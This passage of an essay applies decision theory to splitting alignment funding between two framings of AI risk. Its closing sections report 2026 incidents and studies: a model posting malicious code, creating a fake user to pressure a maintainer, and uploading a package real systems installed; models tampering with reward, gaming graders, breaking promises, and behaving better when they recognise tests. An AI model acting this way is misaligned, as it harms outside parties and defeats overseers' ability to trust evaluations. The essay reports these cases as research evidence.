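Adding a research programme to the list can change the split as much as adding a framing, even if the programme gets no money. Suppose returns are linear, B is a single framing again, and a research group proposes the programme imagined earlier, which would raise the chance of a good outcome to 0.60 if B is correct. The programme would take the whole budget, and it would do nothing if A is correct. The funder turns it down because funding it would mean 40 points of regret under A. But every other split now has 20 points more regret under B, so the minimax-regret split between A and B moves from 67/33 to 33/67.

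This breaks the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the principle that adding an option should not change the choice among the others unless the new option is chosen. The statistician Herman Chernoff raised the objection in 1954 and considered it very serious. Maxmin expected utility never has the problem because it gives each option a score that doesn't depend on the other options, as *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) points out.

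The problem also arises in ordinary planning. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, note that Britain's National Grid uses minimax regret to choose each year's projects for strengthening the electricity network. They construct a case with three projects, X, Y and Z, whose costs are independent and add up. The rule selects only Y when all three are available, but selects both X and Y if Z is withdrawn. Whether X goes ahead therefore depends on a project the planner never builds. They also prove that adding a suitably designed rival can make any option win, provided that option is best in some scenario, which gives firms a way to manipulate the process.

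Other ways of using regret offer only partial protection. Anderson and Zachary find that comparing each option with the median option, instead of the best one, makes this kind of manipulation harder. But they prove that any rule that depends continuously on regrets and ignores irrelevant alternatives amounts to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. A funder who wants to use such a rule, so that unfunded proposals don't affect its answer, must therefore accept using probabilities in effect.

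Manski's *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) defends minimax regret against Chernoff. He points out that Chernoff gave no argument for his principle beyond his own sense of what is reasonable, and that Amartya Sen later argued that such axioms cannot be judged apart from the context of a decision. Manski cares about whether breaking Chernoff's principle makes people worse off, and he observes that doing so never forces a planner to choose an option that another option beats. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, goes further and treats violations of the principle as the behavioural sign of ambiguity.

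Manski's defence works best when the options are given, as with medical treatments. Research groups, however, write their own proposals and have an interest in the funder's benchmark. A new option changes that benchmark only if it is the single best in some state, so a group would need to promise something better than every existing plan in that state, but ambitious promises about alignment are hard to check in advance.

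### Savers who follow the menu

The list of options also affects how ordinary savers divide their money. *Naive Diversification Strategies in Defined Contribution Saving Plans* (Thaler and Benartzi, 2001) found that some people divide their retirement contributions evenly across the funds their plan offers, so the share they put into stocks depends on how many of the funds are stock funds. Chicago Booth's *Getting the Right Asset Allocation Mix* gives figures from 170 American plans. Savers held 49% of their money in stocks when stock funds made up 37% of the options, and 64% when stock funds made up 81%. Thaler calculated that a rational investor would increase the share held in stocks only from 50% to 53% as the proportion of stock funds rose from 33% to 87%.

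Employers may choose funds to suit their workers, which would produce the same pattern. To test this, Thaler and Benartzi looked at a company that had changed its menu. The share in stocks rose after the company added stock funds and again after it removed a bond fund, but this is weak evidence because it comes from only one company. *Offering versus Choice in 401(k) Plans* finds that people tend to divide money evenly among the funds they pick, which may be only a few of those offered, and adds that this could be rational.

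Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, showed in experiments that the way beneficiaries are grouped changes how people divide money among them. Li (2022), in *Diversification bias and partition dependence*, repeated three of these experiments with 607 Americans and found the effect again, though it was much smaller in two of the three. Unlike the original study, Li did not find a weaker effect among people who knew more about the options.

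Stating probabilities only partly solves this, because the way framings are grouped affects the probabilities too. FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in an atlas of replications, reports a mostly successful 2025 replication of experiments in which people's probability estimates changed with how the possibilities were divided. If seeing a list of A, B1 and B2 moved a funder's estimates towards one-third for each, expected value with diminishing returns would give B 33% instead of 11%.

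### Framings that overlap

So far B1 and B2 have either shared all their research or none of it. Suppose instead that a dollar spent on one also does half as much for the other. B's total is then 36% under minimax regret with straight-line returns, between the 33% for one framing and the 40% for two. Under expected value with diminishing returns, it is 16%. A funder deciding whether to count B as one framing or two can therefore ask how much research on one half helps with the other, and past projects may provide some evidence.

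A and B can also overlap. If each dollar spent on one also does half as much for the other, minimax regret with straight-line returns still gives 67/33, but the largest regret falls from 13.3 to 6.7 points. Expected value with diminishing returns moves from 80/20 to 100/0, because money for A already buys much of the progress on B. Overlap in one direction, as when interpretability tools help with oversight, changes the straight-line results more. If research on B helps A half as much as research on A does, and research on A does nothing for B, minimax regret moves to an even split and expected value at p = 0.50 ranks all splits equally.

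### When both framings are right, or neither is

Both framings might be right, in that neither line of research helps without the other. To represent this, we can add a state to the original example in which the chance of a good outcome is 0.20 + 0.80x(1 − x), which is highest at an even split. With straight-line returns, the new state doesn't change the minimax-regret answer, even if the funder is nearly certain that both framings are right. The 67/33 split has a regret of only 2.2 points in the new state, well below the 13.3 points in the other two. Anderson and Zachary prove more generally that when a planner has one quantity to set, such as A's share, and costs behave regularly, two scenarios are enough to determine the minimax answer, however many are on the list. They conclude that planners often replace arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

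Under expected value, the effect of the new state depends on its probability. If A and B share the remaining probability equally, a funder with linear returns begins to hedge once the probability of "both" exceeds 1 in 9. At 1 in 5, the funder splits the money 75/25.

Adding the possibility that neither framing is right doesn't change the choice under expected value or minimax regret, because no split helps in that case. It can change the result under maximin, which ranks splits only by how they do in the worst state. If this is the worst state, and the chance of a good outcome in it is 0.10 whatever the funder does, all the splits tie.

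Long lists cause a different problem for robust satisficing, because each added framing needs its own share of the budget. With diminishing returns and the earlier thresholds of 0.75 and 0.30, B1 and B2 would each need a quarter of the budget, and A's passing shares would narrow from 39–75% to 39–50%. A third version of B would leave no split that passes.

### Framings nobody has thought of

A Bayesian can allow for unknown framings by adding a *catch-all hypothesis*, "something not on this list". Suppose the catch-all gets a probability of 0.20, and A and B get 0.40 each. If no existing research would help in the catch-all case, the split between A and B does not change. The catch-all matters only if the funder can also pay for an open-ended search for new framings, and the funder must then estimate what the search is worth. With diminishing returns, the search gets 5% of the budget if its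 stake is 0.20 and 17% if its stake is 0.40. Funders have no good way to choose between those stakes for a danger they can't describe.

Updating on evidence is difficult for the same reason. Suppose an experimental result is twice as likely if B is correct as if A is. The odds of B against A double, but the result has no definite probability under the catch-all, "something else". The catch-all falls from 20% to 14% if the result is as likely under it as under A, and rises to 25% if the result is as likely as under B.

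Philosophers call the underlying problem *unawareness*, meaning that a person has not conceived of some possibility. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø have proposed that when a new possibility comes to light, the ratios between the old probabilities should stay unchanged. The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object that a new possibility can bear on the old ones unequally. For instance, a funder might favour B because models pursued strange goals under graders that seemed sound. Someone then suggests that the models were imitating stories about rogue AI in their training data, and that cleaning the data would fix the problem. This new framing explains the evidence that had supported B, so it should take more probability from B than from A. A funder who had set aside 20% for the unknown would not have known in advance which framing would lose more.

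Unawareness is more serious for altruists who care about all the consequences of their grants, because an unforeseen framing could make research harmful as well as useless. Let the catch-all again have a probability of 0.20, with straight-line returns. If spending the whole budget on A would lower the chance of a good outcome by 0.40 under the catch-all, A's expected gain falls from 16 points to 8, which is no better than B's. A Bayesian can answer that unknown harms are as likely to come from funding B as from funding A, so they cancel out. That is reasonable if the funder's ignorance is symmetrical, but a funder who can't describe the harms has little basis for claiming that it is.

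Rules without probabilities do no better here. An unlisted framing has no column, so it adds no regret. If the funder adds a column for it, with a stake of 0.20 and a search programme that helps only if that framing is correct, minimax regret with straight-line returns gives 60% to A, 20% to B and 20% to the search. The split is the same whether the funder thinks an unknown framing has a 1% or a 50% chance of being correct.

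Robust decision-making has an advantage here, because its analysts revise the list of states and acts as they go. In a study of California's water supply that Helgeson discusses, analysts reduced 16 uncertain factors to two named scenarios in which the leading plan failed, and put everything else in a leftover category, which contained a quarter of the simulated failures. Even that category contained only futures the model could generate, so it did not test how the plan would fare in unforeseen ones.

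Monitoring can detect problems that planners didn't think to simulate. Helgeson describes a plan for Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport that would raise landing fees for polluting aircraft if emissions rose by more than 10%. The trigger works even if the planners never considered the cause of the rise. An alignment funder could likewise hold back some money and release it if models misbehaved in ways that neither A nor B explained, provided the warning came in time.

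## Whether ambiguity aversion is rational, and right when spending for others

A funder who holds money back and releases it as evidence arrives makes a series of decisions. The funder can plan a response to every possible result in advance, or wait for the result and then decide. Both methods lead to the same grants if the funder assigns one probability to each framing and updates by Bayes' rule, but they can lead to different grants under an ambiguity-averse rule.

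Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue from this that people who avoid ambiguity on Ellsberg's urn are making a mistake (*The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, a 2008 working paper published in a journal in 2009 as *The ambiguity aversion literature*). They use Gilboa and Schmeidler's test of rationality, which is whether a person would still stand by a choice after hearing its implications explained. Many people stand by their choices on the urn when they think about a single draw, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein doubt that they would after seeing what the same attitude leads to over several steps.

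### Changing course after learning something

Ellsberg's urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone who avoids ambiguity would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Suppose a referee draws a ball and announces that it isn't yellow. The first bet now wins only if the ball is black, and the second only if it is red. If the person updates every prior, the probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3, and the probability of red from 1/3 to 1. The bet on red now has the higher minimum expected value, so a person who judges bets by that minimum wants to switch.

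Al-Najjar and Weinstein show how this can lose money for certain. Suppose "red or yellow" is free, while "black or yellow" costs a dollar and allows a switch after the announcement. The person pays the dollar, then switches to red if the ball isn't yellow. If it is yellow, both bets win. Either way, the person gets the free bet's payout minus a dollar.

The announcement also changed the person's probability for red from exactly 1/3 to a wide range. In the extreme form of this, called *dilation*, the range widens whatever the evidence turns out to be. The urn is not a case of full dilation, because hearing that the ball was yellow would have made the probability of red exactly 0.

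### A pilot study on framing B

Suppose the funder starts with a firm probability of 0.50 for framing A instead of the usual range. Returns are linear, and the funder applies maxmin expected utility to outcomes. With only one prior over the framings, the funder plans to give everything to A, which gives a 55% chance of a good outcome.

Before paying out the money, the funder commissions a free pilot study on framing B, in which researchers look for wrongly learned goals in small models. The result will be hard to interpret. If they find such goals, larger models might behave the same way, or the small models might just be too weak to learn the intended goal. Finding none might be reassuring, or it might mean that the models hid them. The funder therefore estimates that, whichever framing is correct, the chance that the study points to it is somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75.

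If the study points to A, the probability of A becomes the chance that the study is right, which is anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. If it points to B, the probability of A becomes the chance that the study is wrong, which has the same range. Either result therefore dilates the precise probability of 0.50 to that range.

The funder now has the same range as in the original two-framing example, so B gets the whole budget after either result. Yet before the study, the funder could calculate that giving everything to B had a 45% chance of success under every prior, compared with 55% for A. Reading the free report therefore lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points. With diminishing returns, the funder moves from 80/20 to 31/69 and loses about 3 points. A funder using the smooth model with η = 8 and equal weight on the two extreme reliabilities moves from 100/0 to 50/50 with straight-line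 returns, and loses 5 points.

A Bayesian would choose a single figure for the study's reliability. If that figure were between 1/3 and 2/3, the study would not change the split. If it were 0.75, following the study would raise the chance of a good outcome from 55% to 57.5%. Free information never lowers a Bayesian's expected result.

Whether this problem arises depends on the study and on whether the funder judges outcomes or the difference made. Suppose p has its original range and a study is known to point to the correct framing two times out of three. A maxmin funder who judges outcomes plans to give everything to whichever framing the study favours, and still wants to do so after seeing the result. One who judges the difference made starts with the same plan, but after a result favouring B gives A a third of the money. This change lowers the guaranteed gain from 16.7 points to 14.4,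 which is still more than the 13.3 points available without a study.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein leave minimax regret out of their critique, but the rule can produce a similar reversal. With the same study, the best plan made in advance gives A 25% of the money if the result favours B. If the funder instead reapplies the rule to the two framings after seeing that result, A gets 67%.

### Turning down two good grants

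The philosopher Adam Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, describes a problem that arises even without new evidence. A person is offered two bets, one after the other, on a proposition such as rain tomorrow. One pays $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains, and the other does the reverse, so taking both makes $5 for certain. The person cares only about money, knows that both offers are coming, and will not change their mind about the weather in between. Elga says that no perfectly rational person would refuse both. But if the person's probability of rain runs from 10% to 80%, each bet has a negative expected value under some prior, so many rules for sets of priors seem to permit refusing both.

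A funder who reviews applications one at a time could make the same mistake. Suppose one small programme would raise the chance of a good outcome by 3 points if A is correct and lower it by 2 if B is correct, while another would lower it by 2 if A is correct and raise it by 3 if B is correct. Funding both would raise the chance by 1 point in either case. But if the probability of A can be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75, each programme alone has a worst expected effect of −0.75 points, so a maxmin funder who judges the difference made by each application rejects both. A maxmin funder who judges outcomes would accept the programme that helps under B.

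One way to avoid refusing both bets is to act on the middle of the range. Elga objects that this defeats the purpose of having a range. If the evidence is too vague to support a probability of exactly 45%, it is just as odd for that evidence to require someone to pay up to $45, and no more, for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains.

Elga concludes that perfect rationality requires a single probability for every proposition. Chandler disputes Elga's argument in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*. An EA Forum post, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, accepts the argument and uses it to dismiss the worry that unawareness leaves altruists with no impartial reason to prefer any action over another, because the worry relies on imprecise probabilities.

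### What the replies cost

Defenders of ambiguity aversion can handle later choices in several ways. The table applies each to the pilot study, assuming linear returns. The last column uses the funder's original probability of 0.50.

| Approach | Reads the study? | Final split | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide afresh after the result | yes | 0/100 | 45% |
| Keep to the original plan | yes | 100/0 | 55% |
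| Look ahead to later choices | no | 100/0 | 55%, if avoiding the study is free |
| Enlarge the set of priors so that updating is consistent | makes no difference | 0/100 | 45% |

*Keeping to the plan* prevents the reversals and the certain losses, and leaves the funder no reason to avoid the study. But it can require the funder to act against its current assessment. Elga imagines Sally, who cares only about money and is deciding whether to bet on rain. Her plan requires her to take the bet if she has already refused the one against rain, but allows her to refuse if she was never offered that one. Her prospects are identical in the two cases, and Elga can't see why a past refusal should bind her.

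Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare plan-keeping to the sunk-cost fallacy. In a version with Ellsberg's urn, a person can pay $30 for an extra prize of $100 if the ball is yellow. If it isn't yellow, they then choose between a $100 bet on red and a $100 bet on black. A maxmin planner buys the extra prize and plans to bet on black, since together they win if the ball is black or yellow. If the extra prize costs $40 instead, the planner doesn't buy it and plans to bet on red. So when a plan-keeper learns that the ball isn't yellow, their bet depends on whether they have already paid for the extra prize, even though their information and the available bets are the same either way.

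Hanany and Klibanoff propose making beliefs fit the plan by discarding the priors that would overturn it. In the pilot study, the funder can keep the plan to fund A only by dropping every value of p below 1/3. This means ruling out that the study is very unreliable if the result favours A, but ruling out that it is very *reliable* if the result favours B. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that beliefs should change only in response to facts. Elga similarly objects to proposals in which actions narrow beliefs, because putting on a poncho would then make people confident of rain.

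These objections are weaker for an institution than for Sally. A foundation can publish its plan or sign a grant for several years, and once grantees rely on that commitment, the foundation has an ordinary reason to keep it. But the plan can cover only results that someone has foreseen, and surprises are likely in alignment research.

*Looking ahead* means taking account of what one will want later when choosing now. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that someone who follows maxmin expected utility and looks ahead will take both bets. They know that if they take the first bet they will also take the second, because doing so turns a possible loss into a certain $5, and that if they refuse the first they will refuse the second and get nothing. Looking ahead also prevents the wasted dollar on Ellsberg's urn.

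The drawback, as Elga notes, is that the person will sometimes pay to avoid relevant information. In the pilot study, the funder foresees that they would give everything to B after reading the report. If returns are linear, they would pay up to half the budget to avoid reading it, because half the budget spent on A gives the same 45% chance as the whole budget spent on B.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein reject a comparison with smokers who throw away their cigarettes because they expect to be tempted. They think a craving has a physical cause that nobody can reason away, whereas people construct a set of priors to help them think and can revise it.

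*Enlarging the set of priors* removes the conflict. Epstein and Schneider's condition, *rectangularity*, requires the set to include every prior that can be built by taking the probabilities of the study's results from one prior in the set and, for each result, the probabilities of the framings after it from any prior in the set. In the pilot study, p could be 0.25 after a result favouring A, and it could also be 0.25 after a result favouring B. A rectangular set must therefore include a prior under which p is 0.25 after either result, and so 0.25 before the study as well.

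The firm 0.50 therefore becomes a range of 0.25 to 0.75 before anyone has run the study. The funder gives everything to B from the start, never changes course and has no reason to avoid the report. But the funder has given up a well-supported probability only because a confusing study was coming. The funder could instead keep the firm 0.50 and say that the theory doesn't apply to studies like this one. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reject that option, because a theory of rational choice should cover whatever information people receive.

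For a funder who expects several rounds of research, committing in writing, before each study, to a response to its results seems to have the fewest drawbacks of these remedies. It preserves the value of the evidence, which looking ahead can destroy, and doesn't require the funder to forget anything.

### Whether reason requires the axioms

All of these replies treat the conflict between plans and later choices as a fault to repair. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, argue that satisfying the axioms can be less rational than violating them. In their example, someone sees a poster for a talk called "Cydophines and Abordites", knows neither word, and must give the probability that all cydophines are abordites. Any number would be consistent with the axioms, but someone who insisted that a particular number was the probability would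 be pretending to know something.

Savage's axioms require a person's choices to be consistent with one another. Someone who is certain that smoking is harmless, and ignores all evidence to the contrary, can still satisfy the axioms. Gilboa and colleagues think that rational beliefs also need support from evidence and reasoning. When consistency requires a precise probability that the evidence doesn't provide, a person has to compromise between the two, and there may be no perfectly rational choice. They compare this to morality, where giving money to one beggar can conflict with treating equally poor people equally.

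They also find the axioms more convincing when the situation supplies the states. The three-colour urn has three states and eight possible bets, and anyone can check afterwards whether the ball was yellow. In Ellsberg's two-urn experiment, an analyst has to invent states such as "black from the known urn and red from the unknown one". These states allow 16 conceivable acts, but only four are on offer. Since the person draws from only one urn, they never learn which state was true.

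The framings are more like the invented states, because nobody will observe what would have happened under a split the funder didn't choose. An alignment funder therefore has a better excuse than Ellsberg's bettors for not following the axioms.

This defence undermines the claim that a rational funder must have a single value for p, but it doesn't show that maxmin expected utility is the right alternative. It also doesn't solve the pilot-study problem or say how much consistency to give up for better-justified beliefs. Gilboa and colleagues accept that a worst-case rule violates an axiom that looks eminently rational, and that the other common solution, relying on a default, can amount to favouring the status quo.

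Al-Najjar and Weinstein, on the Bayesian side, concede in their *Rejoinder* (2009) that Bayesian method doesn't explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them. Both camps therefore agree that something is missing when there is little evidence, but they disagree about whether a preference for caution can make up for it.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that ambiguity aversion comes from ordinary life, where people who offer bets often know more than those who take them, or can alter the odds. Avoiding unclear odds makes sense when buying from a used-car dealer, and people may carry the habit into laboratories where nobody is manipulating anything. On this account, caution is justified when there is an opponent. No opponent chooses which framing is correct, but applicants know more about their projects than the funder does and gain by overstating them, and a deceptive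 model could behave well in a pilot study precisely because B is correct. These are reasons to discount particular evidence, not to act as if B were more likely than the funder thinks.

### Gambling with other people's prospects

Even if caution is reasonable in one's own gambles, a funder of alignment research is gambling on behalf of others. The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended giving a gamble's worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities warrant. Snowden replies that in choices affecting other people's welfare, we should reject risk aversion and maximise expected welfare.

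The disagreement doesn't affect this funder's choice when the probabilities are known. Everyone shares the same outcome, which is either good or not, so people will prefer a 55% chance of avoiding catastrophe to a 45% chance, however heavily they weight catastrophe.

Snowden's principle does not settle how to split the money when the probabilities are in doubt. With straight-line returns, expected welfare is highest at 100/0 if p is 0.50 and at 0/100 if p is 0.25, so an altruist who accepts the principle still has to decide which p to use. One could argue that caution harms the beneficiaries too much, since at the best guess it lowers each one's chance of a good outcome by 10 points. But that figure depends on the best guess, which the cautious funder refuses to rely on.

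Gilboa and colleagues support the opposite view with the example of a health official deciding whether to add a vaccine to the standard package for newborn babies. The vaccine will prevent some deaths and cause others, at unknown rates, and the official will have to face bereaved parents either way. Gilboa and colleagues deny that it would be rational to choose the probabilities arbitrarily and act on them. People spending for others have even more reason to justify the probabilities they use. But this applies to cautious rules too, because a maxmin funder must be able to justify the lowest value of p in the range.

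If caution is permissible, there must be some basis for deciding how cautious to be. Buchak distinguishes three candidates: the giver's own attitudes, the attitudes of the people the giver is trying to help, and an objective standard for choices made on behalf of others.

The giver's own attitude to ambiguity is hard to defend as a guide to spending for others. Under alpha-maximin with linear returns, a programme officer with an optimism of 0.10 would give everything to B, while a successor with an optimism of 0.20 would give everything to A. Everyone's prospects would then depend on the temperament of whoever held the job. People may follow their temperament with their own savings, but the rest of humanity has no reason to accept decisions made that way.

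Using the beneficiaries' attitudes looks better, especially since they share one outcome and no group gains at another's expense. If everyone had the same range for p and the same dislike of ambiguity, a funder who ignored that dislike would choose a split that everyone opposed. In practice people differ, so the split depends on how the funder combines their attitudes. Suppose 60% of people have an optimism of 0 and 40% have an optimism of 1/2. A majority vote gives everything to B, while using the average optimism of 0.20 gives everything to A. With diminishing returns, the two methods give A/B splits of 31/69 and 54/46, respectively. The funder also can't consult many of the people at stake, because they haven't been born and whether they ever exist may depend on the outcome.

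An objective standard doesn't require the survey, but it needs a separate justification. Snowden's principle is one such standard for known risks. Buchak thinks there may be a good case for an objective requirement to be cautious about risk, ambiguity or both. When outcomes are shared, that case has to be about ambiguity alone, because caution about risk doesn't change the choice.

Buchak also asks whether giving is an individual or a collective enterprise. Suppose two funders with equal budgets supply all the money in the field, and returns diminish. One uses maxmin expected utility and wants 31% of the field's money to go to A and 69% to B. The other maximises expected value at p = 0.50 and wants an 80/20 split. If each takes the other's grants as fixed, the cautious funder gives everything to B and the other gives everything to A. The field ends up at 50/50, with each funder spending its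 entire budget counteracting the other. If they treated the money as shared, they would first have to agree on an attitude to ambiguity.

When donors are each cautious about their own contribution, they can do more harm in total. Greaves and colleagues describe two donors, each choosing between a safe project and a risky one. Each safe project saves two lives but does a little harm. Each risky project has an equal chance of saving four lives or none, and exactly one of the two will succeed. If the harm is small enough, donors who dislike uncertainty about the difference they make will both choose the safe project. Together they save four lives and do harm twice, when the two risky projects would have saved four lives and done no harm. The same can happen with mutually exclusive framings. If one donor backs A and another backs B, one of them has certainly backed the wrong framing, but their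 combined money is hedged.

A more practical defence of caution is that it may keep donors giving. Snowden (2015), in an earlier paper on whether risk aversion gives altruists a reason to support several charities, allows that short-term caution may be part of a reasonable strategy for donors who might otherwise lose the motivation to give. A foundation whose board would withdraw after a few failed projects could have a similar reason to include some safer ones. This is a reason to fund work that will show results soon, which may not mean funding both framings.

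## How divided the field is and how its money is split today

Even a justified dislike of ambiguity changes the split only if the range of reasonable probabilities is wide enough. In the two-framing example with straight-line returns, the range for p, the probability of framing A, has to extend below 1/3. The funder therefore needs to know how much informed people disagree and whether recent evidence is reducing that disagreement.

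### What researchers disagree about

Estimates of the total danger from AI vary widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. People who work on the problem also disagree. Before a summit on existential risks in February 2026, 59 attendees estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and the middle half between 14% and 50%. Most people at such a summit already take these risks seriously, so AI researchers as a whole are probably more divided.

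None of these figures is an estimate of p. One researcher might put the total danger at 14% and another at 50%, while both think A is twice as likely as B. Estimating p would require a survey question about which research would do more to lower the danger.

The summit survey asked where money and effort should go, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Takeover by misaligned AI, which covers both A and B, scored −0.14. People using AI to seize power scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources devoted to addressing it. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2032 leaned towards doing more about misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned towards doing less. Only 15% chose technical safety research when asked to pick up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources. For many respondents, the choice between A and B matters less than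 the choice between alignment and politics.

Papers that attendees wrote for the summit broadly agreed that AI safety is short of talent rather than money. If so, returns to money may diminish faster than in the example, which uses a square root. If progress instead grew as the fourth root of a framing's share, the expected-value split at p = 0.50 would move from 80/20 to 72/28, even with no ambiguity about p.

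*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports on an older survey of about 125 alignment researchers. Respondents accurately predicted how the research community ranks different technical approaches, so ignorance of colleagues' views is unlikely to explain much of their disagreement. They also doubted that the field was on track to solve alignment. AE Studio, which ran the survey, concludes that neglected approaches deserve more attention, but the main approaches could also be sound and need more time.

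Published arguments show more directly how low p might be. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that superintelligent AI is very likely to pursue the wrong goals and predicts human extinction if anyone builds it with something like current methods. This view is close to framing B, and a funder convinced by it might well put p below 1/3.

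But Bensinger and colleagues want an aggressive policy response, and a funder can believe that B is correct without believing that research on B will help. Suppose that, if B is correct, spending the whole budget on it would raise the chance of a good outcome by only 0.02 instead of 0.20. With straight-line returns, A would then be the better use of money if p were above about 5%. A funder who takes the most pessimistic view of learned goals can therefore have reason to fund other research instead.

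### How each side reads the evidence of 2026

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, warned an audience in Toronto of a high risk of AI takeover within three years. He told Patel the same month that the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports the worry that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. This is framing A's diagnosis. Geoffrey Hinton, also speaking at the Toronto event, came closer to framing B when he said that a system may give answers people like without pursuing the goals they intended.

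Christiano's main example fits both A and B. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and had deliberately left internet access on. By Christiano's account, the model posted malicious code, and when a human maintainer obstructed it, it created a fake user to argue that the code was acceptable. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Someone who favours A sees a system pursuing task success, as its training had taught it to. Someone who favours B can reply that the developers never meant to reward deceiving strangers, and that the model carried a habit from training into a new situation.

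Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The improvement could come from better training, or from the models recognising that they were in a test. Better training would suggest that repairing the training process works, which favours A. If the models recognised the test, it would remain unclear how they behave when they think nobody is checking, which is B's concern.

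Anthropic's assessment of September 2026 covers four other incidents, in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In the worst case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. When researchers reran it from points in the transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real, it mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

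Anthropic found that the model pursued tasks recklessly and favoured interpretations that let it continue. It saw no sign of goals beyond the assigned task, which counts somewhat against the more alarming versions of B. But it found no single cause for the biased reasoning. The bias appeared in some training runs but did not become more common as training went on, so Anthropic doubts that its training tasks rewarded the bias directly. This evidence fits A less well, although adding tasks designed to teach good behaviour did reduce the bias.

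The best evidence for A is an experiment described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks where it could earn reward by cheating. The resulting model was strongly motivated to get high scores. In simulations it attacked outside computer systems, tampered with its own reward, and gave advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Before this training, it had not misbehaved to the same degree. Faulty rewards can therefore cause serious misalignment, and Anthropic calls defective training tasks a disproportionately large contributor to it, though not the only cause. But the model also extended what it learned well beyond the 80 tasks, and B is about that kind of generalisation.

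Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, found that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, without being prompted to, about how its present actions would shape later versions of itself (Højmark and Newman, 2026, *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*). A model with bad goals could use such reasoning to behave well during training and so keep those goals. In Apollo's examples, GLM-5.3 appeared to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of reward-seeking during training. If they are right, the behaviour that B's supporters fear could start with reward-seeking, the fault that A's supporters want to fix.

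Some tests can distinguish a model that follows its developers' wishes from one that follows its grader. In one, a model promised a supervisor not to edit a file, but could finish its task only by editing it. *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, reports the results for a late training stage of OpenAI's o3, from a study led by Apollo Research with OpenAI's participation. The model broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task even by lying, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The test shows that the grader's preferences strongly affected the model, but not whether a better grader would be enough.

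### Whether the range gets narrower

A finding narrows the funder's range only if people agree on what it means. Even then, one finding that everyone considers twice as likely under A as under B moves the range from 0.25–0.75 to 0.40–0.86. The new range is only slightly narrower because the highest odds are still nine times the lowest. Three such findings would give a range of 0.73 to 0.96.

If people disagree about the finding, the range of probabilities can widen. If the funder thinks it reasonable to read the result as favouring either A or B by 2 to 1, the range becomes 0.14 to 0.86. With diminishing returns, a maxmin funder who judges outcomes then cuts A's share from 31% to 10%, although the finding did not clearly favour B. A funder with a single probability of 0.50 who regards the finding as neutral stays at 80/20.

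Most of the 2026 evidence is of this disputed kind, and test results are becoming harder to interpret. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano telling an audience that models can recognise tests and adjust to what they think the evaluator is looking for. OpenAI found that, by the end of one kind of training, models reasoned so elaborately about how they were being graded that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was in a test. In a quick and tentative experiment, described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) added a line telling the model that its task was part of a benchmark measuring its behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. A low rate of cheating might therefore mean that training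 has improved or that the model has noticed the test.

Anthropic's experiment with the 80 tasks is an exception, because the researchers changed the rewards and observed the effect. It is a good reason to think that work on A helps with present systems, but a weaker reason to raise the bottom of the funder's range, because supporters of B worry mainly about more capable systems. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger considers most current models fairly well aligned but is still very worried about future ones.

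The evidence does more to weaken the assumption that exactly one framing is correct. In several of these cases, a faulty reward seems to have taught a model a habit that it then applied in the wrong place. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic discarded three days of training after a model that had learned to write notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned one began doing so on tasks that didn't. A funder who sees such cases as typical should raise the probability that both framings are right. Even if returns are linear, some hedging maximizes expected value once that probability passes 1 in 9. The events of 2026 may therefore support dividing the money, though for a reason that has little to do with ambiguity.

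### Where the money goes

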